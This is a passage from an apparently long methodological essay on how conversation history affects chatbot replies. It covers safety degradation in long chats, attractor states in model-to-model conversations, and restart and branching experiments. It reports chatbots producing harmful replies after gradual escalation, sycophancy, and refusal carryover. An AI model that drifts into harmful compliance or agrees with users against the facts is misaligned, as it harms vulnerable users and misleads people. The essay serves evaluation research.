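
In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but did not specify which of the three causes is at work.

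That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations, tested on cases chosen because the models were likely to fail them. It also reported that the updated GPT-5 stayed safe more reliably in long conversations about self-harm. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by a further 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in cases involving harm to others.

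Progress has not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's models, describes tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol still did better than versions of GPT-5.5 Instant from before June, which scored about 84% and 85%. OpenAI saw no similar increase in bad replies during its trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The tests are deliberately difficult and leave out ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so Sol's 9.9% failure rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

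The score also combines replies from every point in the conversation, so a model that fails on one reply in ten throughout would score the same as one that is safe for nine turns and always fails on the tenth. Only the second has the problem OpenAI described in 2025. Reporting the failure rate by turn would tell them apart.

OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports safer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol's, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Anthropic's system cards mostly compare each model with the one before. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's behaviour over several turns was in line with Opus 4.8's, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than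 previous models did. Similar results in such comparisons could mean that both models hold steady to the end or that both deteriorate at the same rate.

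## When different conversations end in the same place

In most of the experiments so far, earlier turns change later replies. But some conversations start differently and still end alike, and one long transcript can then show something stable about the model. How much it shows depends on how many starting points lead to that ending, and on whether the model or the experimental set-up causes it.

### One basin or two

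A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, a state that a process moves toward and returns to after a small push. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin. If the landscape has two valleys separated by a ridge, marbles released just to either side of the ridge end in different valleys. The ridge is a tipping point, where a small difference decides the outcome. We can predict where every marble will end up from watching one only if the landscape is a bowl, and we can't tell from one marble whether it is.

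Let p_T(y | h₀) be the probability that the reply at turn *T* is *y* when the conversation starts from *h*₀, averaged over everything that could happen in between. Conversations converge if, for any two starts *h*₀ and *h*₀′ in a stated range, p_T(y | h₀) and p_T(y | h₀′) become more alike as *T* grows. The sticky chain converges in this sense, but the urn doesn't.

Conversations that start differently can converge on the same mixture of endings rather than on a single ending. For example, each start might lead to one ending 55% of the time and to several others the rest of the time. The starting point would then make no difference in the long run, but a single transcript would still be a poor guide to the mixture.

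### Claude talking to Claude

The best-known case comes from the system card, or test report, that Anthropic published with Claude 4 in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them little more than an instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training.

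The subject varied little across 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times each on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The style varied more. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, but more than four-fifths of the transcripts contained none, so reading only that one would give a false impression of the usual style.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* states that more than 90% of Claude's conversations went through the whole progression, but Anthropic gives that figure only for the early shift to philosophy.

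The spiritual ending was much rarer under other conditions. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically after the philosophy and thanks but before the spiritual phase. In automated audits that gave Claude a task or a role, it reached the "bliss" state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations, including one that had begun with plans for a covert network on the dark web.

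Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Claude has a slight leaning toward spiritual themes, which grows when the model keeps building on its own output. As an invented example, suppose a spiritual reply starts with a probability of 2%, and each turn raises its odds by 15%. The probability is 5% after seven turns and 57% after thirty. A user who changed the subject would interrupt this growth, but a second copy of the model has the same leaning and adds to it.

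Later Claude models' conversations tend to end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The "bliss" ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Exchanges dwindled to single emoji in 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations and about 65% of those by Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview most often got stuck in coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop, which happened in 55% of its conversations. The attractor therefore depends on the model version. None of these endings accounted for more than about two-thirds of a model's conversations.

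Reports on other companies' models are less systematic. According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a forum post about 30-turn conversations between copies of a model, GPT-5.2 tends to start engineering projects. In one exchange, its two copies kept revising a template for a "Growth Contract" that neither could fill in. Another conversation ended oddly, with a model taking its partner for a human. When asked about it, the poster replied that this had happened only once and that they hadn't run many conversations.

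### A different partner

A model's own copy is an unusual partner because it shares all the model's leanings. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* therefore compared copies with other partners in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The researchers turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. When models debated their own copies, the replies of different models started in a shared region, but each model's replies then moved toward a separate region. Selected models reached similar regions in three repeated runs. The models also separated when the researchers gave both copies a neutral role instead of opposing sides.

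The paper backs this up with a separation score, which was above 1 for all eight models it lists. This adds little, because the score can't be below 1. It divides the average squared distance between the final replies of model A and those of its nearest neighbour, B, by the spread of A's own final replies. With *W* for each model's spread and *g* for the gap between their centres, that works out as

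S = 1 + (W_B + g²) / W_A

Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight scored below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence than these scores.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated its own copy. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart than when each debated its own copy. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way toward its partner's usual end point, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Chance would produce some apparent movement, because a model wouldn't end at exactly the same point twice even with the same partner. Still, the differences between pairs suggest that the ending depends on both participants.

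Pairs of models can also get stuck repeating a phrase. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations of up to 25 turns ended with the two models repeating each other's last message. The repetition began early in some conversations and only in the last few turns of others, and in some it never began. An investigator who stopped at the tenth turn would have missed much of the repetition.

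### Cycles and levels

Convergence can also mean settling into a cycle. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on. The wording settled into a stable cycle instead of drifting ever further from the original. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes this cycle as having two steps, in which version A leads to version B and B leads back to A.

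Some repetition is inevitable if the model always picks the most likely token and the texts have a limited length. The number of possible texts is then finite, so one must eventually recur, and everything after it repeats. The notable finding is how short the cycles are. A chat can't repeat itself in quite this way, because its history keeps growing. The 2025 paper proposes a simple intervention that breaks the cycles and restores variety while preserving the meaning. A user who asks for a shorter version or a different tone might well have the same effect.

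*Drift No More?* (2025) examines drift in rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Drift levelled off at a limited amount with some random variation around it, and reminders of the goal reduced it. A simple rule that behaves this way is

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + a − b × dₜ + noise

where *d* is the amount of drift, *a* is a steady push away from the goal and *b* is the strength of the pull back. Drift settles around a/b. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, it settles around 4, and a reminder that halves the push lowers the level to 2.

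This is good evidence that models don't inevitably get worse with every turn, but weaker evidence that conversations end in the same place, because *d* measures distance, not direction. Two conversations can drift equally far and end with opposite views, much as the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant.

### A formula for the tipping point

If a conversation has two basins, it would be useful to know when it is about to cross from one to the other. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula for this. It appeared in the journal *Patterns* on October 8, 2026, as Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* reported. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, a preprint from May, set out the formula and its tests. It has three ingredients, each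 a list of numbers taken from a late layer of the model:

- *C* is the conversation so far, averaged over its tokens.
- *B* is the average for six phrases that exemplify a desirable answer, such as "The Earth is round".
- *D* is the average for six phrases that exemplify an undesirable one, such as "The Earth is flat".

The formula compares these lists by their dot products, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The dot product is large when two lists point in similar directions and contain large numbers. Attention gives more weight to content with a larger dot product, so if C · D is greater than C · B, the formula predicts that undesirable content will appear immediately.

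If C · B is greater, the reply starts out desirable, and each desirable sentence adds another *B* to the text. This keeps the reply desirable as long as B · B is greater than B · D. But if B · D is greater, each desirable sentence strengthens the pull of *D* more than that of *B*, and the reply tips after *n** sentences or phrases:

n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (C − B))

The fraction is the number of desirable sentences needed to cancel *B*'s initial lead. The exponential adjusts for how much attention the original conversation receives compared with the new sentences.

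Suppose the lists have two numbers each, with *C* = (1, −1), *B* = (1, 0) and *D* = (1.2, 1). Then C · B is 1 and C · D is 0.2, so *B* starts with a lead of 0.8. Each desirable sentence reduces the lead by B · D − B · B, or 0.2. The exponential equals 1 here, so the reply tips after 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 sentences. If *D* were (0.9, 1), B · D would be less than B · B and the reply would never tip.

The main test used seven models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Pythia with 12 billion, and three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether undesirable content would appear immediately or later in 19 of the 21 model-question combinations, or 18 of 19 without two borderline cases. The test did not score the exact value of *n**.

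Johnson and Huo compare this result with a coin toss, which is too easy a standard if most replies tip immediately. A better comparison would be a rule that always predicts an immediate tip. For the six smallest models, Johnson and Huo also classified each generated sentence by its meaning. In 16 of 18 cases, these classifications agreed with the token-based results on whether undesirable content came first. Both disagreements involved negation, since a sentence and its denial share most of their words and the formula therefore treats them as similar.

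The seven models are also old or small, and none had been trained as a chat assistant. For commercial chatbots, the preprint relies on tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which users planning violence gradually escalated their requests. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity, so the same kind of escalation did not lead every chatbot to the same place. Johnson and Huo match general features of these results to terms in the formula, which is much weaker than predicting when a particular chatbot will tip.

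The largest test used 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The odds of an undesirable reply were much higher when a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable (an odds ratio of 4.7), while the length of the conversation made no clear difference. This fits the formula but doesn't test it directly, because the analysis used labels for each message rather than the model's activations. A user who returns to the same delusion throughout a conversation could also produce this pattern, even if no reply affected the next. The correlation between one reply's label and the next was only 0.09, compared with about −0.07 when the researchers shuffled the replies within each conversation.

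A finding about question order may be more relevant here. According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), Johnson and Huo asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. From either conversation alone, the models would appear to have a settled disposition to answer that way.

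### The model or the set-up

If a model reaches the same view from many ordinary starting points, a single long conversation is good evidence of that view, even though every reply in it depends on the turns before it. Two copies of Claude talking without a task are not an ordinary starting point, because people bring their own subjects, object to what they read, and leave when they have what they came for.

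Anthropic has figures from real use that allow a rough comparison. It screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of Claude Opus 4 and found 1,787 in which Claude expressed extreme happiness. Philosophical exploration of consciousness accounted for 3.9% of these, or about 70 conversations. The screen would have missed calmer discussions of the subject, so this isn't the full rate, but it is far below the 90% or more in Claude's conversations with itself.

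The way an investigator measures the ending can also make conversations look alike. *Mapping LLM attractor states* sorted DeepSeek-V3's states into clusters by asking the model a fixed question. One reader objected that a very different question might not produce the same clusters, which would mean that they partly reflect the question. Similarly, a model may tell one user the same story about itself in several new chats because of something those chats share, such as stored memory.

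To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator can vary the start, the partner and the length.

| What to vary | Result that points to the model | Result that points to the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Start: an open invitation, a work task, a personal problem | Every start leads to the same mix of endings | Only the open invitation leads there |
| Partner: a copy, another model, a simulated user with a goal, a person | The ending survives a change of partner | The ending appears only with a copy |
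| Length: seven turns, 30 or 100, with and without the option to stop | Conversations grow alike within the length of ordinary use | They grow alike only after most users would have left |

Conversations from different starts should also be compared with repeated runs from one start. If two runs from the same start differ as much as two runs from different starts, the start no longer matters, even if the endings vary widely. Interrupting the conversation then tests whether a common ending is an attractor. At the twenty-fifth turn, the partner asks for help with a spreadsheet, stays on that subject for a few turns, and then lets the model choose what to discuss. If the model returns to cosmic unity, the ending is an attractor. If it stays with spreadsheets, the earlier conversations may have ended alike only because nobody had changed the subject.

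## Testing whether the history made the difference

To test whether earlier turns affected a particular reply, an investigator has to ask the model the same question with those turns and without them. Interrupting a conversation instead tests whether its ending is stable.

### The restart experiment

Suppose that, after a long conversation about traffic, a user asks whether the city should ban cars from its centre, and the model recommends a ban. The test of whether the conversation mattered has six steps:

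1. Fix the wording of the final question and the rule for scoring replies.
2. Ask the question 100 times after the full history, drawing each reply from exactly the same text.
3. Collect another 100 replies in the same way, to measure the retest baseline.
4. Ask the question 100 times in a fresh chat, with the same system prompt and settings and no stored memory.
5. Ask it 100 times after irrelevant text of the same length as the history.
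6. Ask it 100 times after the same earlier questions and answers in a different order.

The distance between the replies to two histories is

d(h, h′) = ½ Σ |p(y | h) − p(y | h′)|

where the sum runs over the categories of reply. It is 0 if the two mixtures of replies are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With only two categories, it is the difference between two percentages. Comparing averages can miss a change. If ratings that were all 50 become half 0 and half 100, the average stays the same although every rating has moved.

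The results might look like this invented example:

| Text before the question | Replies recommending the ban |
|---|---|
| Full history | 72 of 100 |
| Full history again | 68 of 100 |
| Nothing (fresh chat) | 41 of 100 |
| Irrelevant text | 44 of 100 |
| Full history, reordered | 70 of 100 |

Running the same history again changes the result by 4 points, while removing the history changes it by about 30, so the history made a difference. Its length isn't the reason, because irrelevant text gives almost the same result as a fresh chat. The order of the earlier questions hardly matters. With fewer replies, repeat runs would differ much more. If a model is evenly split between two answers, two sets of ten replies to the same history differ by about 18 points on average.

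### Choosing the controls

The final question has to make sense on its own. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last message of 180 real conversations, once with the earlier turns and once without. In 44.7% of conversations, after weighting the sample to match the larger collections it came from, the two answers differed in a way that could change what the user did next. Some of these differences reflect missing information rather than a change in the model's opinion, because a user may end with a message like "Which one would you choose?", which nobody could answer without the earlier turns.

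Tannenbaum also drew only one reply per condition and acknowledges that this leaves ordinary variation unmeasured. In a third condition, a summary of up to 160 words replaced the earlier turns, and 30.8% of the answers still differed from the full-conversation answer. Rerunning the full conversation would probably produce no more differences than that, so removing the earlier turns accounts for roughly 14 or more of the 44.7 points.

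The retest baseline also has to come from the same period as the other conditions. In their study of false answers, Dutta and colleagues repeated 276 requests three times each within one run, and the three outputs always matched. But results differed between runs. After the full history, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases in this run, compared with only 7 in an earlier one. In a fresh chat, it answered correctly in 41 cases during the later run. The gap between the fresh chat and the full history was therefore 25 cases within the later run, but it would have been 34 if the full-history figure had come from the earlier run.

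Dutta and colleagues call a fresh chat a "composite reset" because it removes the user's pressure, the model's false answer and everything else at once. In a fourth condition, the history contained only the original question and the model's correct answer. Llama then answered correctly 32 times, fewer than in a fresh chat, although this difference could be due to chance. Testing with a fresh chat can show that the history mattered, but researchers need to edit individual turns to find out which part mattered.

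Irrelevant text should match the history in both length and number of turns. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested models on conversations in which the user's requirements changed. Its control conversations had the same number of turns, but the user stated the final requirements at the start and then only confirmed them. On 21 math problems, the average score was 0.952 for a single message and 0.667 for both the conversations with changing requirements and the control, so the changes themselves did no measurable harm. On most other kinds of task, the control scored much closer to the single message, so the changes did lower scores there.

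Irrelevant text also differs from the history in subject and format, so narrower controls are often useful. To test whether a run of "yes" verdicts influences the next one, Temkit compared histories containing 90% yes verdicts with histories that were half yes and half no, keeping the format and kind of content the same. Shnaidman included histories that mentioned the wrong answer without arguing for it, which helps separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of seeing the answer.

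A history taken from a real user sometimes has no matched control. *DelusionEval* (2026) varied how many earlier messages a model received from such conversations. It then used a regression to separate the effect of the number of messages from the effect of how often the same behaviour had already appeared in the chatbot's replies.

The effect of reordering varies between models. In *CAPE* (2025), the personality profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable when the order of the questions changed. Those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted markedly, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether survey questions about nearby or distant housing came first. The order changed the estimates from all four models in its main comparison, but had no detectable effect on the human estimate.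 The paper did not directly compare the size of the order effect in models and people, so this doesn't establish that the models are more sensitive to order.

If reordering has no effect, the history may still matter a great deal, as it does in Pólya's urn.

### A therapy interview with its history removed

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) applied the restart test to what chatbots say about themselves when addressed as therapy clients. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini told life stories in which training was a painful childhood, and Gemini described its trainers as "Strict Parents". Claude repeatedly declined the role. The stories may reflect how a model usually describes itself, or they may develop over the conversation as the model builds on its earlier answers.

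The main experiment had 200 sessions, spread equally over five versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. It varied three things independently, giving eight combinations with 25 sessions each:

- Frame: the model was a therapy client, or the subject of an autobiographical interview.
- Warmth: the interviewer was supportive or restrained.
- History: the session was one continuous conversation, or each question went into a new chat.

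Every session had two unrelated tasks and the same eleven open questions in the same order, including one about what the model's "inner critic" tells it. Coders who didn't know the session's condition checked each reply for eleven themes, including punishment or shame, fear of replacement and pressure from evaluation. A session's total is the number of themes found across all its replies.

Removing the history barely changed the total. The difference was g = 0.13, where g is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the session totals. If the totals follow a bell curve, a random session with its history would have a higher total than a random one without it about 54% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.41, so a modest effect remains possible.

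This result is evidence against the idea that a model tells such a story only after building it up over many turns. But the researchers repeated the framing message in every new chat, and in the warm therapy condition it told the model that it was the client and could fully trust the therapist. Many of the questions also assume that the model has a fear, a failure or an inner critic. The result is therefore evidence of how these models describe themselves when an interviewer gives them this role and these questions. It doesn't show that they would describe themselves this way to a user who asked a plainer question.

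Khadangi and colleagues also report that the first answer contained an average of 2.33 themes both with and without the history. Neither condition has any earlier answers at the first question, so the match serves as a retest baseline, not as evidence about history. The average does show that the themes appear before any conversation has built up.

The history affected how the answers developed. Over the first ten questions, the number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 per question in continuous conversations and fell by 0.037 per question in the new chats. The fall must come from the questions, because only they changed from one new chat to the next. The effect of the history is the difference between the two trends, 0.081 themes per question. Someone who quotes a late answer from a long interview would therefore tend to overstate how many themes the model raises when the same question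 comes first.

The continuous conversations probably had fewer themes than the new chats in some early answers and more in later ones, which a comparison of totals alone would hide. If the gap had started at zero and widened by 0.081 with each question, the continuous conversations would have totaled almost four more themes over ten questions, but the totals differed by less than 4%, or roughly one theme.

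The eleventh question is a poor test of the history's effect. It asks the model to return to "the earlier conversation" and name the themes that keep repeating, but a new chat has no earlier conversation. The new chats produced 75% as many themes on this question as the continuous ones, and some of that difference may arise because the question doesn't fit a new chat.

The overall figure of 0.13 is an average across products that behaved differently, so it does not describe each one well. Grok Fast produced clearly more themes with its history, while the results for the other four were uncertain and differed in direction. The experiment also had no condition with irrelevant text, so the rising trend could partly reflect the length of the conversation rather than what the model had said about itself.

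A high total also doesn't necessarily mean that a model portrays itself as distressed, because a plain statement that it learned from a dataset and has limits can count as two themes. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to describe themselves in the third person and without emotional language. Shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but the total hardly changed (g = −0.07).

Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable pattern of describing themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint, and that the conversation determines how emotional the description becomes. They don't claim that the models suffer. The same themes appeared when a performance review replaced therapy, which supports their view that the therapy role isn't needed to produce them. A performance review also asks about failures and evaluators, though, so it is fairly similar to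 the original interview. The therapy frame raised the total by g = 0.50, considerably more than the history did.

### The therapist's manner and the anxiety scores

In another experiment, Khadangi and colleagues ran 100 sessions that ended with the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. It has seven items, each scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more falls in the moderate or severe range for people. The interviewer adopted each of four manners in 25 sessions.

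| Interviewer's manner | Average score | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist, who asks for each answer to be reframed | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interviewer who invites the model to reject misleading emotional claims | 0.00 | 0% |

(One session of the last kind produced no scores because the model declined every item.)

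These differences are far too large to be chance, so the models aren't reporting a fixed level of anxiety regardless of setting. Across all four manners, 44% of the scored sessions fall in the moderate or severe range, but that figure isn't representative of any one manner. The models recognized the questionnaire in every session, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the differences.

It is less clear which part of the interviewer's manner matters. The neutral interviewer was less warm than the therapist, called the model a respondent instead of a client, and asked for shorter answers. In the 200-session experiment, where warmth varied separately from the role, warmth tended to reduce the number of themes slightly and reduced Gemini's a lot. So the client role may contribute more to the high scores than warmth does, although the two experiments measured different things.

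The history may contribute as well. Every model answered thirteen open questions before the questionnaire. The cognitive therapist responded to each answer by asking the model to pick out something that sounded like "a global negative belief", so by the end the history contained a long series of such beliefs. The experiment didn't include a condition that gave the questionnaire in a fresh chat, immediately after the opening message, which would have shown how much of the score comes from the manner alone.

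### When similar questions produce a run of refusals

Watching a conversation without restarting it can make carryover look much stronger than it is. Simhi and colleagues measured carryover with the two-state chain described earlier. For refusals, the chain depends on the probability that a refusal follows a refusal and the probability that an answer follows an answer. Their sum is the trace of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities for moving between the two states.

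If the previous reply makes no difference and the model refuses 70% of requests, a refusal follows a refusal with probability 0.7 and a non-refusal follows a non-refusal with probability 0.3, so the trace is 1. If every reply repeats the one before, the trace is 2. The sticky chain, which repeats the previous reply with probability 0.9, has a trace of 1.8.

The researchers tested three open-weight models on two sets of potentially harmful requests. The trace was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57 for SORRY-Bench and 0.89 + 0.70 = 1.59 for Do-Not-Answer, the highest of any behaviour they studied.

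But the questions were also ordered by similarity. Each conversation started with a random question and continued with the most similar one left each time, which kept the topic coherent. A model that refuses one request about weapons is likely to refuse another, even in a fresh chat, so a run of refusals may reflect a run of similar requests.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the requests on some topics and 20% on others, and no reply influences any other. Three-quarters of the requests come from the first group of topics, and neighbouring requests always come from the same group. If *p* is a request's own refusal rate and p̄ is the average rate, then

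trace = 1 + Var(p) / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

where Var(p) is the variance of the refusal rates. Here p̄ is 0.7625 and the variance is 0.105, which gives a trace of 1.58. The two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.68, almost exactly what Simhi and colleagues found. Their refusal figures are therefore what we could see with no carryover at all.

Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with the questions in random order, and the traces for refusal fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They interpret this as evidence that carryover needs a coherent topic. The traces would also fall in the invented example, because shuffling separates the similar requests. Shuffling changes both the coherence of the conversation and the similarity of neighbouring questions, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

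A better comparison is to hold the question fixed and test whether the model's response depends on its previous response. The last column below is the sum of the two probabilities that Simhi and colleagues report for this test.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions together | Questions shuffled | Question held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
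| Sycophancy, user gives right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user gives wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| False answers (Natural Questions) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| False answers (TriviaQA) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

For refusal, the excess over 1 falls from 0.57 to 0.17 on one set and from 0.59 to 0.05 on the other. This suggests that most of the apparent carryover came from the questions, but does not establish it, because the first two columns average three models and the last covers only Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed-question test also used only those questions, from a pool of 200, that had appeared after both kinds of reply, and these may not be typical.

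Even the fixed-question test isn't a true experiment, because a refusal usually follows a request that looks harmful, and both stay in the history. The request could make the model more cautious even if the refusal had no effect.

Repeated questions give better evidence that the history affects some refusals. In the conversations with similar questions, some questions came up more than once. Llama refused at least once and answered at least once for about 10% of these repeated questions from SORRY-Bench and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer. The software always chose the most likely token, so rerunning the same history should almost never change the response. The different histories are therefore the likely cause of the mixed responses.

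GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the sycophancy and false-answer questions. The researchers didn't test these models on refusal, because filters outside the models could have affected the results. Similarity between neighbouring questions could have raised these traces too.

### True and spurious state dependence

Economists have studied the same problem in unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. Losing a job may itself damage their prospects, or they may have had worse prospects all along. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first possibility true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. In the second case, past unemployment predicts future unemployment only because it reveals a lasting difference between people.

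Heckman explains the distinction with four kinds of urn, each of which has a counterpart in a conversation:

| What happens to the urn | Does a past draw predict the next? | Does it change the next? | Counterpart with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same urn, and its contents never change | No | No | Every request has the same chance of refusal |
| Each person has a different urn, and its contents never change | Yes | No | Each conversation stays on one topic |
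| Drawing a red ball adds more red balls | Yes | Yes | A refusal makes the next one more likely |
| Random balls replace some of the contents after every draw | Yes, but less over time | No | The conversation moves gradually between topics |

The last row most resembles the conversations in Simhi and colleagues' study, where each question was close to the one before but could be far from the first. They found that the latest reply predicted the next one much better than earlier replies did. Either fading carryover or a gradual change of topic would produce this pattern.

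Heckman studied employment by following the same people over time and allowing for differences between them. Among married women past their childbearing years, past employment still affected current employment, but methods that controlled poorly for the differences between women greatly exaggerated this effect. The equivalent for a chat model is to measure each question's refusal rate in a fresh chat before looking for any effect of the previous reply. Allowing each conversation its own average isn't enough, because the topic can change within a conversation.

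For some processes, no number of transcripts can separate true from spurious dependence. Pólya's urn, starting with one yes ball and one no ball, shows true dependence. A coin shows spurious dependence if its chance p of landing on yes is fixed before the conversation, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The coin's tosses don't affect one another, yet both processes give every possible sequence the same probability. For two yeses followed by a no, the urn gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The coin gives the average of p² × (1 − p) over all values of p, which is also 1/12.

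An intervention can distinguish the urn from the coin. Adding a yes ball to the urn before the first draw raises the chance of drawing a yes from 1/2 to 2/3, but writing a "yes" at the top of the coin's record leaves the coin's chance of a yes at 1/2. The inserted answers in *Written Once, Read Differently* were an intervention of this kind.

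## Resampling and branching a conversation

An investigator can find which turn changed a conversation's outcome by continuing the conversation many times from each of several points and seeing where the likely ending changes.

### The procedure

Suppose again that a conversation about traffic ended with the model recommending a ban on cars. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the exact text the model received before each of its replies, along with the model version, the temperature and all other settings.
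2. Choose the points to branch from, such as the start of the conversation and the point after each reply.
3. At each point, draw *k* new replies from the unchanged history.
4. Continue each of the *k* branches to an agreed end, such as the answer to the final question.
5. Score every ending by a fixed rule, here 1 if the model recommends the ban and 0 if it does not.
6. Average the scores at each point and find where the average changes most.

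Let V(h) be the chance that a conversation continuing from history *h* ends with the recommendation. The average in step 6 estimates V(h). V(h) differs from μ(h), which describes only the next reply.

Suppose the user's questions follow a script, and the estimates are 0.30 at the start, 0.32 after the model's first reply and 0.85 after its second. An estimate from *k* draws has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/k), which is largest when V is 0.5, so with 50 draws per point it is at most about 0.07. The difference between two estimates has a larger standard error, about 0.09 for the change after the first reply and 0.08 for the change after the second. The rise of 0.02 could easily be chance, but the rise of 0.53 is more than six standard errors, so the conversation turned at the second reply.

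An investigator who checks many points will find some sizeable changes by chance. If the true value stays at 0.5, the largest single-step increase in 20 successive steps will typically be nearly 0.2. The largest step therefore needs a second measurement with new samples.

### Averaging over the branches

The value at any point must equal the average value after all the replies the model could write there, weighted by their probabilities:

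V(h) = Σ p(y | h) × V(h, y)

Here (h, y) is the history with the reply *y* added. In the example, the values after every possible second reply must average 0.32, weighted by each reply's probability. Replies that lead to 0.85 can therefore have a total probability of at most 0.32 / 0.85, or 38%, even if all the others lead to 0. If their total probability is 20%, the others must average about 0.19. Whenever the value jumps up by a large amount, the model could easily have replied differently at that point.

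The rule also helps catch mistakes. If the average over a fair sample of second replies differs from 0.32 by more than sampling error would explain, the text, the settings or the model has probably changed between runs.

The value averages 0.30 at every turn across all the conversations that could follow from the start. But a transcript published because it ended with the recommendation has a value of 1 at its end, so its value must have risen from 0.30, and the rise itself is not a finding. Branching shows whether the rise happened at one reply or over many.

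When the user's messages aren't scripted, the jump may come from the user. The investigator then needs a branch point before and after every user message, and has to decide who writes the new user messages. The estimates from the 50 draws at each point, however precise, apply only to this conversation.

### What to save

The text and the settings are enough to branch an ordinary chat. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, also changes things outside the conversation. If it has cancelled a flight, the booking has to be restored before branching from a point before the cancellation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, a testing system that handles this by saving the tools' database before each user message. It also saves the agent's working notes, the state of the simulated user and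 the random seed, which determines the software's random draws.

DIVERT restores a saved point in the conversation and then changes the user's message. If the history is left unchanged, each draw needs a new seed, because reusing a seed may produce the same reply each time. A cache, which stores replies for reuse, can cause the same problem. Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, avoids it by keeping separate cache entries for branches with identical input, according to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.target*.

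An identifier computed from the saved text can confirm that two draws started from the same history. In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025) compute one from the messages, so identical conversations always get the same identifier.

### Branching a model's reasoning

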